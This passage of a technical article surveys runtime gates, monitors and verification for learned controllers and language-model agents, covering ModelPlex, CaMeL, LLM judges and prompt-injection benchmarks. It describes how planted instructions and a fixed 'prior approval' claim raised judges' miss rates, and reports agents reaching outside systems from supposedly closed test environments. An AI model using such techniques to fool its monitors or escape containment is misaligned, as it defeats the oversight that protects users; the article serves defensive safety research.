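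Leaving the gate out of training reduced performance more in the *FAITH* experiments. In a version of the Circle task, a policy trained with the learned filter averaged 19.20 over three seeds. Using the filter only at deployment lowered the average to 8.96. The researchers then froze the finished filter and trained a new policy with it in place, which scored 18.46 with no violations. Developers who change the policy can therefore keep the gate, but they may need to train the new policy with it to maintain performance.

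### How close a gate has to come to perfect

A perfect gate requires the exact viability kernel. Oh and colleagues note that the standard way of computing it doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables. Their robot car had 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task, so they used learned approximations.

For very simple systems, engineers can test the theorem almost directly. In one *FAITH* experiment, a point moving along a line with limited acceleration had to stay between −1 and 1, but the rewards drew it towards −2 and 2. The best safe controller, which the researchers worked out by hand, scored −219.37. A policy trained behind an exact barrier filter scored −219.40. A policy trained behind a barrier filter that ignored the acceleration limit scored −241.39 on a cautious setting. On a bolder setting, every run with that filter had a violation.

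The proof also indicates how a sound but overly cautious gate limits performance. If the gate admits only some of the safe actions and replaces every other action with an admitted one, the policy can still choose freely among the admitted actions. Training can therefore approach the best performance possible with those actions, but not that of the best safe policy. On a dry road, for example, training cannot make a car behind the wet-road gate brake as late as it safely could. Engineers can reduce this loss only by improving the gate.

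Even with a perfect gate, a near-optimal policy may not finish its task. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 when it arrives, the trip takes 100 steps, and each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by 5 per cent. At the start, arriving is worth about 0.006, so a policy that leaves the car parked and earns nothing is within about 0.006 of the best possible score. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing different rewards, but the theorem still doesn't establish that a given trained network will arrive. That requires testing the network or proving something about it.

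## Guarantees that hold only while monitored assumptions hold

Proofs about a network and proofs about a gate both give conditional guarantees. Written out exactly, such a guarantee has this form:

*If assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold throughout the run, no violation occurs during the run.*

If an assumption fails, even for a second, the proof no longer guarantees safety. The system may still be safe, for example when a car's brakes are weaker than assumed but the road is empty.

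The usual remedy is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs and switch to the fallback when one fails. The system's safety then also depends on how well the monitor and the fallback work.

### The risk that remains with a monitor

For a system with a monitor, the guarantee becomes a sum of risks:

P(violation) ≤ R + M + F

- R is the probability of a violation while the assumptions hold. It covers mistakes in the proof, any risk the specification accepts, and harm from false alarms, since a fallback such as pulling over has dangers of its own.
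- M is the probability that an assumption fails and the monitor misses it or raises the alarm too late.
- F is the probability that the alarm comes in time but the fallback doesn't prevent a violation.

Every run with a violation falls into at least one of these groups, so the union bound gives the sum.

Suppose the car's brakes are weaker than assumed on one run in 1,000. The monitor misses a tenth of these failures or detects them too late, and the fallback fails after one timely alarm in 20. M is then 0.0001 and F is 0.000045. If R is 0.00001, the total is 0.000155, or about one run in 6,500. Without a monitor, the limit would be about one run in 1,000. A better proof that reduced R to zero would lower the total by only about 6 per cent, so the engineers should work on the monitor first.

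The same sum applies to a policy verified offline.

Hobbs and colleagues give the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation as one in a billion flight hours. If an assumption fails once in a million flight hours, the monitor and fallback together can let through at most one of these failures in 1,000 to meet that threshold. To demonstrate this by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need to simulate about 3,000 failures that resemble real ones, without a single violation.

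### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Engineers who write a monitor by hand may omit an assumption that the proof depends on. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) avoids this by deriving the monitor from the verified model with a theorem prover, a program that constructs proofs from fixed rules.

The main example is a tank whose water level, x, must stay between 0 and a maximum, m. A controller measures the level at least once every ε seconds and sets the net inflow, f, which is negative when the tank drains. In the model, the controller may choose any f from −1 to (m − x)/ε. The highest of these inflows fills the tank exactly to m after ε seconds, so the tank never overflows in the model.

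The theorem prover then tries to prove that the model could have taken the tank from one measurement to the next. It can't prove this for all numbers, because some changes are impossible in the model. The conditions it is left with become the runtime check. If the level was x, and t seconds later it is x⁺, the check is:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f × t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Theorem 1 applies when engineers have proved a model safe and the run starts in a state the model allows. If every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check, the latest measured state is safe. Each pass means that the model could have produced that step, so the model could have produced the whole run. Since every run of the model is safe, this one is too.

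The theorem covers only what has already happened, so the tank may already have overflowed when a pair of measurements fails the check, as Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge. They therefore describe three monitors. A controller monitor acts as a gate by checking each command before it takes effect. A model monitor compares consecutive measurements, as above. A prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the real system deviated from the model by up to a stated amount before the next measurement.

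Suppose the controller runs every two seconds and an unexpected extra inflow adds 0.05 units of water a second. If the controller has just chosen the highest permitted inflow, the tank overflows by 0.1 units before the model monitor can detect the problem. A prediction monitor that allows for this disturbance limits f to (m − x)/2 − 0.05, which prevents the overflow but doesn't guarantee safety under a larger disturbance. Mitsch and Platzer state that if reality can depart from the model without limit, no controller can guarantee safety.

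A simulation of the tank used a controller monitor and a model monitor. Four seconds into the run, the controller monitor blocked an excessive inflow and drained the tank instead. An extra inflow of 0.05 units a second began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at 14. The disturbance was small enough for draining to keep the tank safe. A gate that checked only commands would have missed the disturbance because the command was acceptable.

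The checks can be quick to run. Mitsch and Platzer's automatic method produced controller monitors for a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system, each with 78 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations. Model monitors must also check the physics, and an earlier version of the method needed 1,111 operations for the cruise control and 19,850 for the speed-limit system. Evaluating a formula for one set of measurements still takes time proportional to its length, whereas proving it for all possible values can take doubly exponential time.

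*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those in the Simplex architecture. Both can trigger a fallback, but ModelPlex monitors come with a correctness proof and check the whole model as well as the controller's decisions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. Mitsch and Platzer left one step unverified, the translation of the formula into machine code. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that extends the proof to the executable program.

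### A learner that may improvise when the model fails

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses these monitors to train a policy. While the model monitor passes, the learner can choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. When the model monitor fails, the learner can choose any action, because the proof that the accepted actions are safe no longer applies. The paper's main theorem states that the learner stays safe throughout training if the environment always matches the model.

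The researchers tested the method on a simple adaptive cruise control, which has to follow another car without hitting it or losing track of it. The cars behaved as modelled in one environment, while the other had a 5 per cent chance of a disturbance that reduced the gap between them by two units. After training, the researchers tried the policies from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. The table shows how many starts led to each outcome after 100,000 training steps.

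| Environment | Training | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed | with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed | without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all the crashes, but the car still lost track of the one ahead from about 96 per cent of starting states. The theorem doesn't cover the disturbed environment, so the five crashes there don't contradict it.

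The disturbed test is also fairly easy. Fulton and Platzer described the cars by their relative position partly to make a return to modelled states more likely after a disturbance. The model can hold again one step after a sudden change in the gap, but worn brakes would keep violating it. For a car already on the road, a fallback such as braking would usually be better than trying unverified actions.

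Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that matched the model. This made little difference when disturbances were small, but at the highest setting it cut the number of starts that led to crashes from 41 to 34. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton, 2019) argues that acting well under a single accurate model is not enough in complex environments, and introduces ways of updating a model that preserve its verification.

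### How much confidence to place in a monitor

Sensor noise often prevents a monitor from determining with certainty whether an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts with a neural controller verified offline under stated assumptions, and uses monitors to estimate the probability that each assumption holds. If the proof needs two assumptions, and their monitors give independent probabilities of 95 and 90 per cent, the confidence that the proof applies is their product, 85.5 per cent.

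The proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they hold. A combined monitor therefore overestimates the probability of safety by no more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, with a 33 per cent chance that one of its fins would stick. In each system, one monitor checked whether the state was among those the proof covered, and another checked whether recent motion matched the model.

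One measure of such a monitor is how often it gives higher confidence to a moment with a safe outcome than to one with an unsafe outcome. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. On the hill, the two monitors scored 70 and 67 per cent separately, and the product of their confidences scored 78. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors scored 80 and 66 per cent separately, and the product scored 82. The product did better in both cases but still ranked about one pair in five wrongly.

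The researchers then recalibrated the monitors with a larger penalty for overconfidence, which made the product suitably cautious for the underwater vehicle. On the hill, the product's worst overestimate of safety stayed at about 18 percentage points, because one monitor had become more overconfident in its most confident predictions, which are the ones that would stop a fallback from taking over. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors "as an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

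Shared causes of failure are another problem. Suppose a car can drive safely as long as at least one of its two distance sensors works, and the confidence in each is 95 per cent. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. If fog always disables both, the chance is 5 per cent, 20 times as high. Ruchkin and colleagues' error bounds assume conditional independence, and they warn that this assumption may not be cautious when failures have a common cause.

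They tuned the monitors on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half, so both halves could include the same kinds of failure, such as stuck fins. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the monitors would respond to a kind of failure missing from the data, such as a flooded motor.

### Monitors and fallbacks have assumptions too

A sceptic can object that monitoring only moves the problem, because the monitor and the fallback need guarantees of their own. Suppose the car's brakes have worn down and can decelerate it at only 3 m/s² instead of 5. As on the wet road, the car holds 20 m/s until it is 50 m from the wall, and nothing reveals the weakness until the fallback applies the brakes.

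One second later, the car is moving at 17 m/s instead of the expected 15, so a model monitor raises the alarm. The car now has 31.5 m left and needs about 48 m to stop. The alarm can only trigger full braking, which is already under way, so the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. The monitor worked correctly, but the braking fallback depended on the assumption that had failed.

A better design tests the brakes before the car needs them. If the car brakes hard for one second on a clear road and slows by only 3 m/s, the gate can start assuming a deceleration of 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, it then allows 67 m for stopping instead of 40. But a test shows only how the brakes work at that moment, so the guarantee now assumes that they won't weaken much before the next test. If engineers can show that the brakes lose at most 0.2 m/s² between tests, the gate can assume 4.8 m/s² after a test result of 5, and the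 stopping distance rises only to about 42 m.

Engineers could also add a second, independent brake. If it can slow the car at 3 m/s² and the monitor needs one second to detect a complete failure of the main brakes, the car travels 20 m during that second and another 67 m while the second brake stops it. To keep this fallback available, the gate has to start braking at a distance of 87 m or more, even on the many trips when the main brakes work. Both brakes still depend on the same tyres and road, so ice could make both ineffective at once.

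A monitor may also be unable to detect a failed assumption. In the earlier example, a sensor reads 60 m when the wall is 50 m away. If it always reads 10 m too high, its readings still fall by the expected 20 m each second, so the model monitor finds no mismatch before the car is too close to stop. A second sensor would reveal the problem only if its error were different.

Other failures become visible only when it is too late. The model monitor tests only the road under the car, so it cannot detect ice just before a wall until the car is on it. In the Cruise crash, the taxi's software misclassified the collision and so chose a dangerous fallback.

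Monitoring always leaves some assumption unchecked, but it can replace an assumption with one that is much easier to support with evidence. For example, regular brake tests can replace "the brakes always deliver 5 m/s²" with "the brakes lose at most 0.2 m/s² between tests".

### Whether a real guarantee would need monitoring

One criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that runtime monitoring, though a good idea, would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee, so planning to monitor a system amounts to admitting that they don't have one.

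Guarantees about physical systems depend on assumptions. If engineers calculate that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, weighing the lorries checks that the calculation applies, without casting doubt on the calculation itself. Weighing them would be pointless only if the engineers were already certain that no heavier lorry would arrive.

The criticism does apply when developers use the word "guarantee" without stating the conditions. A developer who advertises a proven one-in-a-million risk but leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong has reported only R, and the larger risk may come from M and F.

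Safety engineers already specify the conditions under which a safety case holds. ETN-SAS (2020), a European research network on autonomous systems, limits a safety case to "a given application in a defined operating environment", so one written for a car on dry roads doesn't cover the same car on ice.

### Certifying a gated aircraft

Of the fields covered here, aviation has the most developed guidance on gates. ASTM's standard F3269-17 covers ways to "safely bound" the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard to learned components and says the gated architecture should ideally be verified with formal methods.

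*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the revised standard, F3269-21, and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. It presents gates as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which a neural network taxis an aircraft under such an architecture.

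In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) build an assurance argument for a neural controller under the US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. They consider such controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the handbook because the networks are complex and may keep learning in use. They therefore place the controller behind an active set invariance filter, a gate that changes commands only as much as safety requires.

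An assurance argument breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. An argument for the car could include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence before use | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the gate | inspection of the wiring and software | comparison of approved and executed commands |
| The brakes deliver at least 4.8 m/s² | braking trials on the roads the car will use | regular brake tests |
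| The distance reading is accurate to within 1 m | sensor trials in the permitted weather | comparison with a second type of sensor |
| Full braking keeps the car within its safe set | mathematical proof | checks on the proof's assumptions |

No row depends on how the network chooses its actions, so retraining it leaves the argument intact.

A table like this can include only assumptions that somebody has thought of. Hazard analysis is a way to find others before an accident reveals them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies one such method to a neural controller with a gate.

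Engineers can also learn from the monitor's alarms. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising a model when the real system often departs from it, even if the fallback has prevented any harm. Suppose the car's safety case assumes weak brakes on one run in 1,000, but the monitor finds them on ten of the first 2,000 runs. If the assumed rate were right, engineers would expect two cases, and only about one in 20,000 sets of 2,000 runs would have ten or more. They should reopen the safety case, even though the car hasn't crashed.

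## Software agents that act through tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things such as send an email, move money or change a file. Each call names a function and supplies its inputs, such as a recipient and an amount. The language model that chooses the calls is the policy, and the gate checks each call before it takes effect.

Ray gives the example of an assistant that can send emails and make payments under three rules. It must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day, or send anything after the user has withdrawn permission. A simple program can check the payment cap and the withdrawal of permission exactly. The rule about personal information is harder to check, because someone or something has to judge whether an email contains any.

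### What becomes easier

Refusing a tool call usually changes nothing. An unsent email does no damage while the agent waits, whereas a car at 20 m/s keeps moving after a command is refused. The fallback can therefore often be doing nothing, which makes premise 4 much easier to satisfy.

Blocking an action is usually safe, but it can cause harm when a job is half finished. Suppose an agent has taken a server offline for repairs, and the gate then blocks the command to restart it. Customers are left without a service. Before allowing the first step of such a job, the gate has to make sure that the agent or a fallback can finish or undo the work.

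Tool calls are also discrete, and software can log them exactly. The gate can therefore track total payments against the cap without relying on noisy sensors, as long as all the agent's payments pass through it.

Engineers can also analyse such rules in advance. Ray proves that software can check whether a set of caps, quotas and permission rules could ever block anything, which would reveal mistakes that leave a rule with no effect. No program can do this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can fall as well as rise and that rules can test for zero.

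### What becomes harder

Nobody has an equation for what a recipient will do with an email or how a changed settings file will affect a company's systems. Rules for agents therefore tend to refer to details of the action, such as the tool, the file path or the recipient, rather than to its consequences. This makes the rules easier to check, but an action can obey all of them and still do harm.

Steps that look harmless individually can also cause harm together. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a private file and to send requests to a language model run by an outside company. The agent leaks the file if it includes the contents in a request. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, doesn't prevent this because both steps stay within its limits. The gate would need a record of which data influenced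 each request, much as the water tank's shield needed a timer.

Mistakes are often permanent, too, since nobody can unsend an email.

### A proof about the boundary between agent and tools

An agent framework is the software that passes a model's requests to its tools. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that such a framework can enforce a policy whatever the model requests. They represent the model as a procedure that can return any action the framework's interface can express. The proof therefore assumes nothing about the model's training, abilities or aims, just as the earlier induction assumed nothing about π.

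Engineers first prove that a simplified model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then show that a detailed model of how the framework operates starts in a matching state, and that each of its steps matches a step of the simplified model, with the same action and a corresponding effect. They also show that whenever the simplified step obeys the policy, the detailed one does too. By induction, every effect in every run of the detailed model obeys the policy.

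Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using an interface with four types of action. The policy restricted file reads to the agent's workspace, restricted tool calls to an approved list, and limited the number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified them. The researchers ran this process four times on two agent workflows. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, but Dafny needed only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a workflow. When tested with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, the resulting program recorded only permitted effects.

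This strongly supports premise 6, since the gate was small enough for software to write a proof of it. How much protection the proof gives depends on the policy. The PocketFlow policy restricts which tools the agent can call, but not what it sends through them. If the approved list included an email tool, the agent could send any file in its workspace to anyone. Engineers could add a rule about recipients, but the method can't cover requirements such as honesty, which depend on the meaning of what the model writes. Approving a tool that runs arbitrary commands would make the guarantee nearly worthless, because the agent could use it to take almost any action.

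The specification can be wrong as well. In one experiment, the model writing the specification had access to the framework's code and detected that a standard template didn't fit. The model left one of the template's fields unused, so a rule about everything recorded in that field was true only because the field was always empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and three extra checks for weak specifications missed the problem. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

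### Whether every action passes through the gate

The proof assumes that every outside effect the agent can cause must go through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity, and it is premise 1 of the argument for gates. The proof doesn't cover direct access to files or the network, or faults in the programming language, operating system or hardware, so they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox.

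Other designs make a similar assumption. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* checks the programs an agent writes, but its guarantee doesn't extend to external commands that those programs start. Only a list of permitted commands protects against those. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) warns that rules based on the text of a command are brittle, because the gate must correctly interpret every form a command can take.

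Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that agents in tests during 2026 reached real outside systems from environments that people had thought were closed. The claim that a gate covers every action therefore needs empirical evidence, and engineers need to check it again whenever they add a tool or change the network.

### Judges that make mistakes

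A gate needs a judge, often another language model, to enforce a rule such as "no personal information". The judge gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Premise 6 is doubtful in this case because the judge may be as hard to verify as the policy.

Lowering the gate's threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows that, for a fixed stream of proposals and fixed information about them, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions for any given rate of missed violations. Combining judges or rewording their prompts can't lower that minimum unless it gives the gate new information.

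Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The judges scored the risk of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. For a random pair of one task and one goal, a judge rated the attacker's goal as riskier 66 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Larger models were not consistently better.

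Ray then set thresholds to keep the rate of missed violations below a target. The method sorts the scores of n known violations from lowest to highest and, for a target rate δ, uses the score at position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down, as the threshold. If future violations resemble the known ones, the average miss rate stays within the target. With 17 known violations and a 5 per cent target, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No known score is low enough to use as the threshold, so the gate has to block everything, as happened with all 23 judges.

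With a 10 per cent target, a gate using Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless tasks. More example violations would help, and 19 are enough to avoid blocking everything at a 5 per cent limit. But if that limit covers a run of 100 actions and is split equally among them, engineers need at least 1,999 example violations. Ray notes that they can avoid splitting the limit by calibrating on whole runs, if they have enough comparable ones.

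These judges saw only short descriptions of tasks, so judges that see the agent's full history might do better. In another test, Ray showed judges 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one action followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction from a tool's output, which had no authority to give orders. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score about 97 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters did so only 56 per cent of the time. Information about where an instruction came from can therefore help a judge a lot, but some judges make little use of it.

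An attacker can also influence what the judge reads. When Ray added a short, fixed claim of prior approval to the 35 violations, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 23 to 80 per cent. The payment cap isn't vulnerable to this, because the gate calculates it from the amount, recipient and date.

### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

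Two agents that behave identically without a gate can respond differently to a refusal, with one giving up and the other trying a different harmful action. Nobody could tell them apart from records of ungated runs, but the persistent agent needs a gate that keeps blocking. Ray proves that such records, even together with the judge's scores, are not enough in general to determine the best achievable balance between safety and unnecessary refusals.

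A gate can block fewer harmless proposals if it keeps a record of its own refusals. In a two-step example with the risk of a violation held at 5 per cent, Ray calculated that a gate with a record of the first step must block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the time must block 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold must block 1.14.

Ray also ran a small language-model agent on AgentDojo with two gates, whose judges had 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smaller judge had a lower threshold, which made its gate stricter. Each set-up had 949 runs, all with an attack present.

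| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Larger judge, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Smaller judge, strict threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a quarter. The lenient gate's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. In 560 runs on office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85 per cent of calls in those tasks and cut task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

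Ray repeated the other 389 runs with and without the strict gate. In 34 cases the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in five it succeeded only with it. Ray attributes these five to the gate, since a refusal can change what the agent does next. But some may be due to chance, because the model's answers varied slightly between runs. This variation also changed the number of successful attacks without a gate from 45 to 38.

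### When the agent submits a whole program

Some agents write a program that makes many tool calls, and the gate has to decide from the code whether to run it. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a limit on such gates in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. The proof assumes that the programming language can express any computation and has no time limit, that the rules judge programs only by their visible behaviour, and that every verdict must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check.

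If a rule forbids a program from performing a certain operation, a gate can confirm any violation by running the program until the operation occurs. But no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

To prove this, Pérez-Acle considers programs that run some other computation and perform the forbidden operation only if that computation finishes. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. Rules that approved all the safe programs and no others would therefore identify every computation that never finishes. Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do this.

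One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To certify the program as safe, the gate would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

Two other requirements are confidentiality, which means that a program's public output is the same whatever the secret is, and that the program eventually answers every request. For each requirement, no set of checkable rules can identify all the compliant programs or all the violating ones.

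With a time limit, the gate can check any of these requirements by running the program in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. Any such faster checker would be wrong about a program that runs that checker on its own code, performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing otherwise.

The theorem doesn't rule out useful gates. A gate can approve a limited set of programs that includes all those it must allow and none it must refuse, even if it rejects other safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, works this way. A runtime gate can also block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program ever will.

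The difficult programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Eight-step test runs missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs that had 24 instructions, but 128-step runs missed none. These rates may not apply to programs that agents write, and an attacker can delay a violation until after any fixed-length test ends.

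### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) defends against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in an email or web page. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls in a restricted language. Another reads untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against policies.

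*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes a program that reads a channel's messages, extracts Bob's email address from them and sends him a note. An attacker's message could change the extracted address, but it couldn't add a payment to the program. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block a note to the attacker's address. It would also block a note to Bob's real address, because either address would come from the same untrusted messages.

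CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. This is feasible because the language excludes features such as unrestricted loops. The checker assumes that the permitted loops can repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. It can verify requirements that a gate can't enforce just by refusing actions, such as "every open incident ticket is eventually closed". If the program fails, the model receives an example of the problem and can revise its plan. In effect, this is offline verification of one short plan. The check can show that the plan includes the call that closes the ticket, but not that the ticketing system will work.

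The labels are part of the state that the gate relies on, so premise 3 fails if they are wrong or missing. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found this problem in a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. When one agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another, the receiving agent treated the whole message as trusted, so protecting each agent separately didn't protect the whole system. Their new design sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time with separately protected agents, and never with the new design.

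Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identify gaps in CaMeL that arise within a single agent. For example, suppose a program changes a variable only if a secret has a certain value. If the program skips the change, the variable still reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't label it as secret. They built an interpreter for a new language and used a proof checker to verify how it tracks labels. Their guarantee covers every program in that language.

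### What these guarantees cost

The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks agents completed when nobody attacked them. The banking results come from Garby and colleagues, who ran 16 tasks three times each with models including GPT-5.2. They built the RANDORI agent on their interpreter. The Slack results come from *Language-Based Agent Control*, which introduces the ELBA system. It used 21 tasks and four models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. The ranges show how results varied across models.

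| Tasks | System | Completed with policies | Completed without policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | CaMeL | 18 of 48 | 32–34 of 48 |
| Banking | RANDORI | 31–36 of 48 | always enforced |
| Slack | CaMeL | 4–6 of 21 | 13–17 of 21 |
| Slack | ELBA | 8–10 of 21 | 14–18 of 21 |

CaMeL's policies reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half in banking and by about two thirds in Slack. ELBA lets a model read data and then decide what to do next, but restricts the model's tools according to what it has read. ELBA's policies reduced the number of completed tasks by around 40 per cent.

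Ordinary tests may not show the benefit of policies when the models are this capable. In the Slack tests, every model resisted all the standard attacks even without policies. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case by forcing ELBA's sub-agents to obey any injected instruction. Between 16 and 42 per cent of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, while none succeeded with policies in 735 runs per model.

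The loss in task performance depends heavily on whether the policies conflict with the tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* required agents to write programs that a compiler could check for forbidden access. On airline and retail customer-service tasks, three models did slightly better than with ordinary tool calls. On a programming benchmark, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. These results suggest that writing checkable programs does not in itself reduce performance much. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance loss from their multi-agent design tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones.

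RANDORI recovers much of the lost usefulness by letting the model declare, before it sees any untrusted data, that the program may trust a particular item. With this option, the two models that Garby and colleagues tested completed 31 and 36 of the 48 banking runs, up from 26 and 30 without it. The option also weakens the guarantee. Two of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels correctly identified the file as the source but couldn't show whether the request was genuine.

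## How far offline verification of a policy reaches, and what it adds to a gate

If engineers proved the policy itself safe, they would not need a gate for safety, as long as the proof's assumptions held. When the policy is a neural network that controls a machine, the proof must cover the network and the world model together, because each action changes the state from which the network chooses the next one. Engineers call this closed-loop verification.

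### Following a set of states through time

A closed-loop verifier follows a whole set of starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows only one. At each step, the verifier bounds the actions the network could choose from any state in the current set. It then applies the world model to those states and actions to get a new set containing every state the system could be in one step later. If none of these sets includes a violation, no run from the starting set can include one within the steps covered.

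Bounding the network's output is difficult because the output isn't a straight-line function of the input. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If a unit's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0 and at most (x + 1)/2. The verifier can quickly carry these two bounds through the next layer, but they are loose. At x = 0 the upper bound is 0.5, although the true output is 0. The verifier can remove this error by treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases, since the unit follows a straight line in each. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units might need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

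Errors also build up from step to step. Suppose the car starts 75 m from the wall, moving at 19 to 20 m/s. Once a second, its network sets the braking rate to a quarter of the current speed, which is 5 m/s² at 20 m/s. After one second, the car is moving at 14.25 to 15 m/s. It covers less than 70 m however long it drives, so it never hits the wall.

A verifier that stores only the highest and lowest value of each quantity finds that the network brakes at between 4.75 and 5 m/s². It must allow for the slowest car braking hardest and the fastest car braking most gently, which gives speeds from 14 to 15.25 m/s. The real network brakes hardest at the highest speed, but the verifier has discarded that connection. The true range of speeds shrinks by a quarter every second, while the calculated range grows by a quarter. By the ninth second, the calculated set includes a collision.

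This result is inconclusive because the collision exists only in the overestimate. The verifier can divide the starting speeds into ten narrower ranges and follow each one separately, which postpones the false collision by about six seconds. But for a system with six state variables, dividing every variable's range into ten would produce a million sets. For this car, it is better to record that the braking rate is always v/4, which makes the calculated speeds exact.

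*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a verifier called CLIPPER that combines the two methods. It can carry linear relationships between variables across time steps, and it splits the unit or state variable that seems likely to tighten the result most. It can also split the set of states partway through a run. In two tests with a fixed number of splits, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

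### Proving that the system never leaves a set

Certificate methods don't follow the system through time. Engineers look for a set S that contains the starting states and no violations, and prove that a single step under the policy never leads out of it:

*For every state x in S and every disturbance w within the bounds, f(x, π(x), w) lies in S.*

This is the same proof that a gate needs for its fallback, but with the network's action π(x) in place of β(x). The same induction therefore shows that the system stays safe forever.

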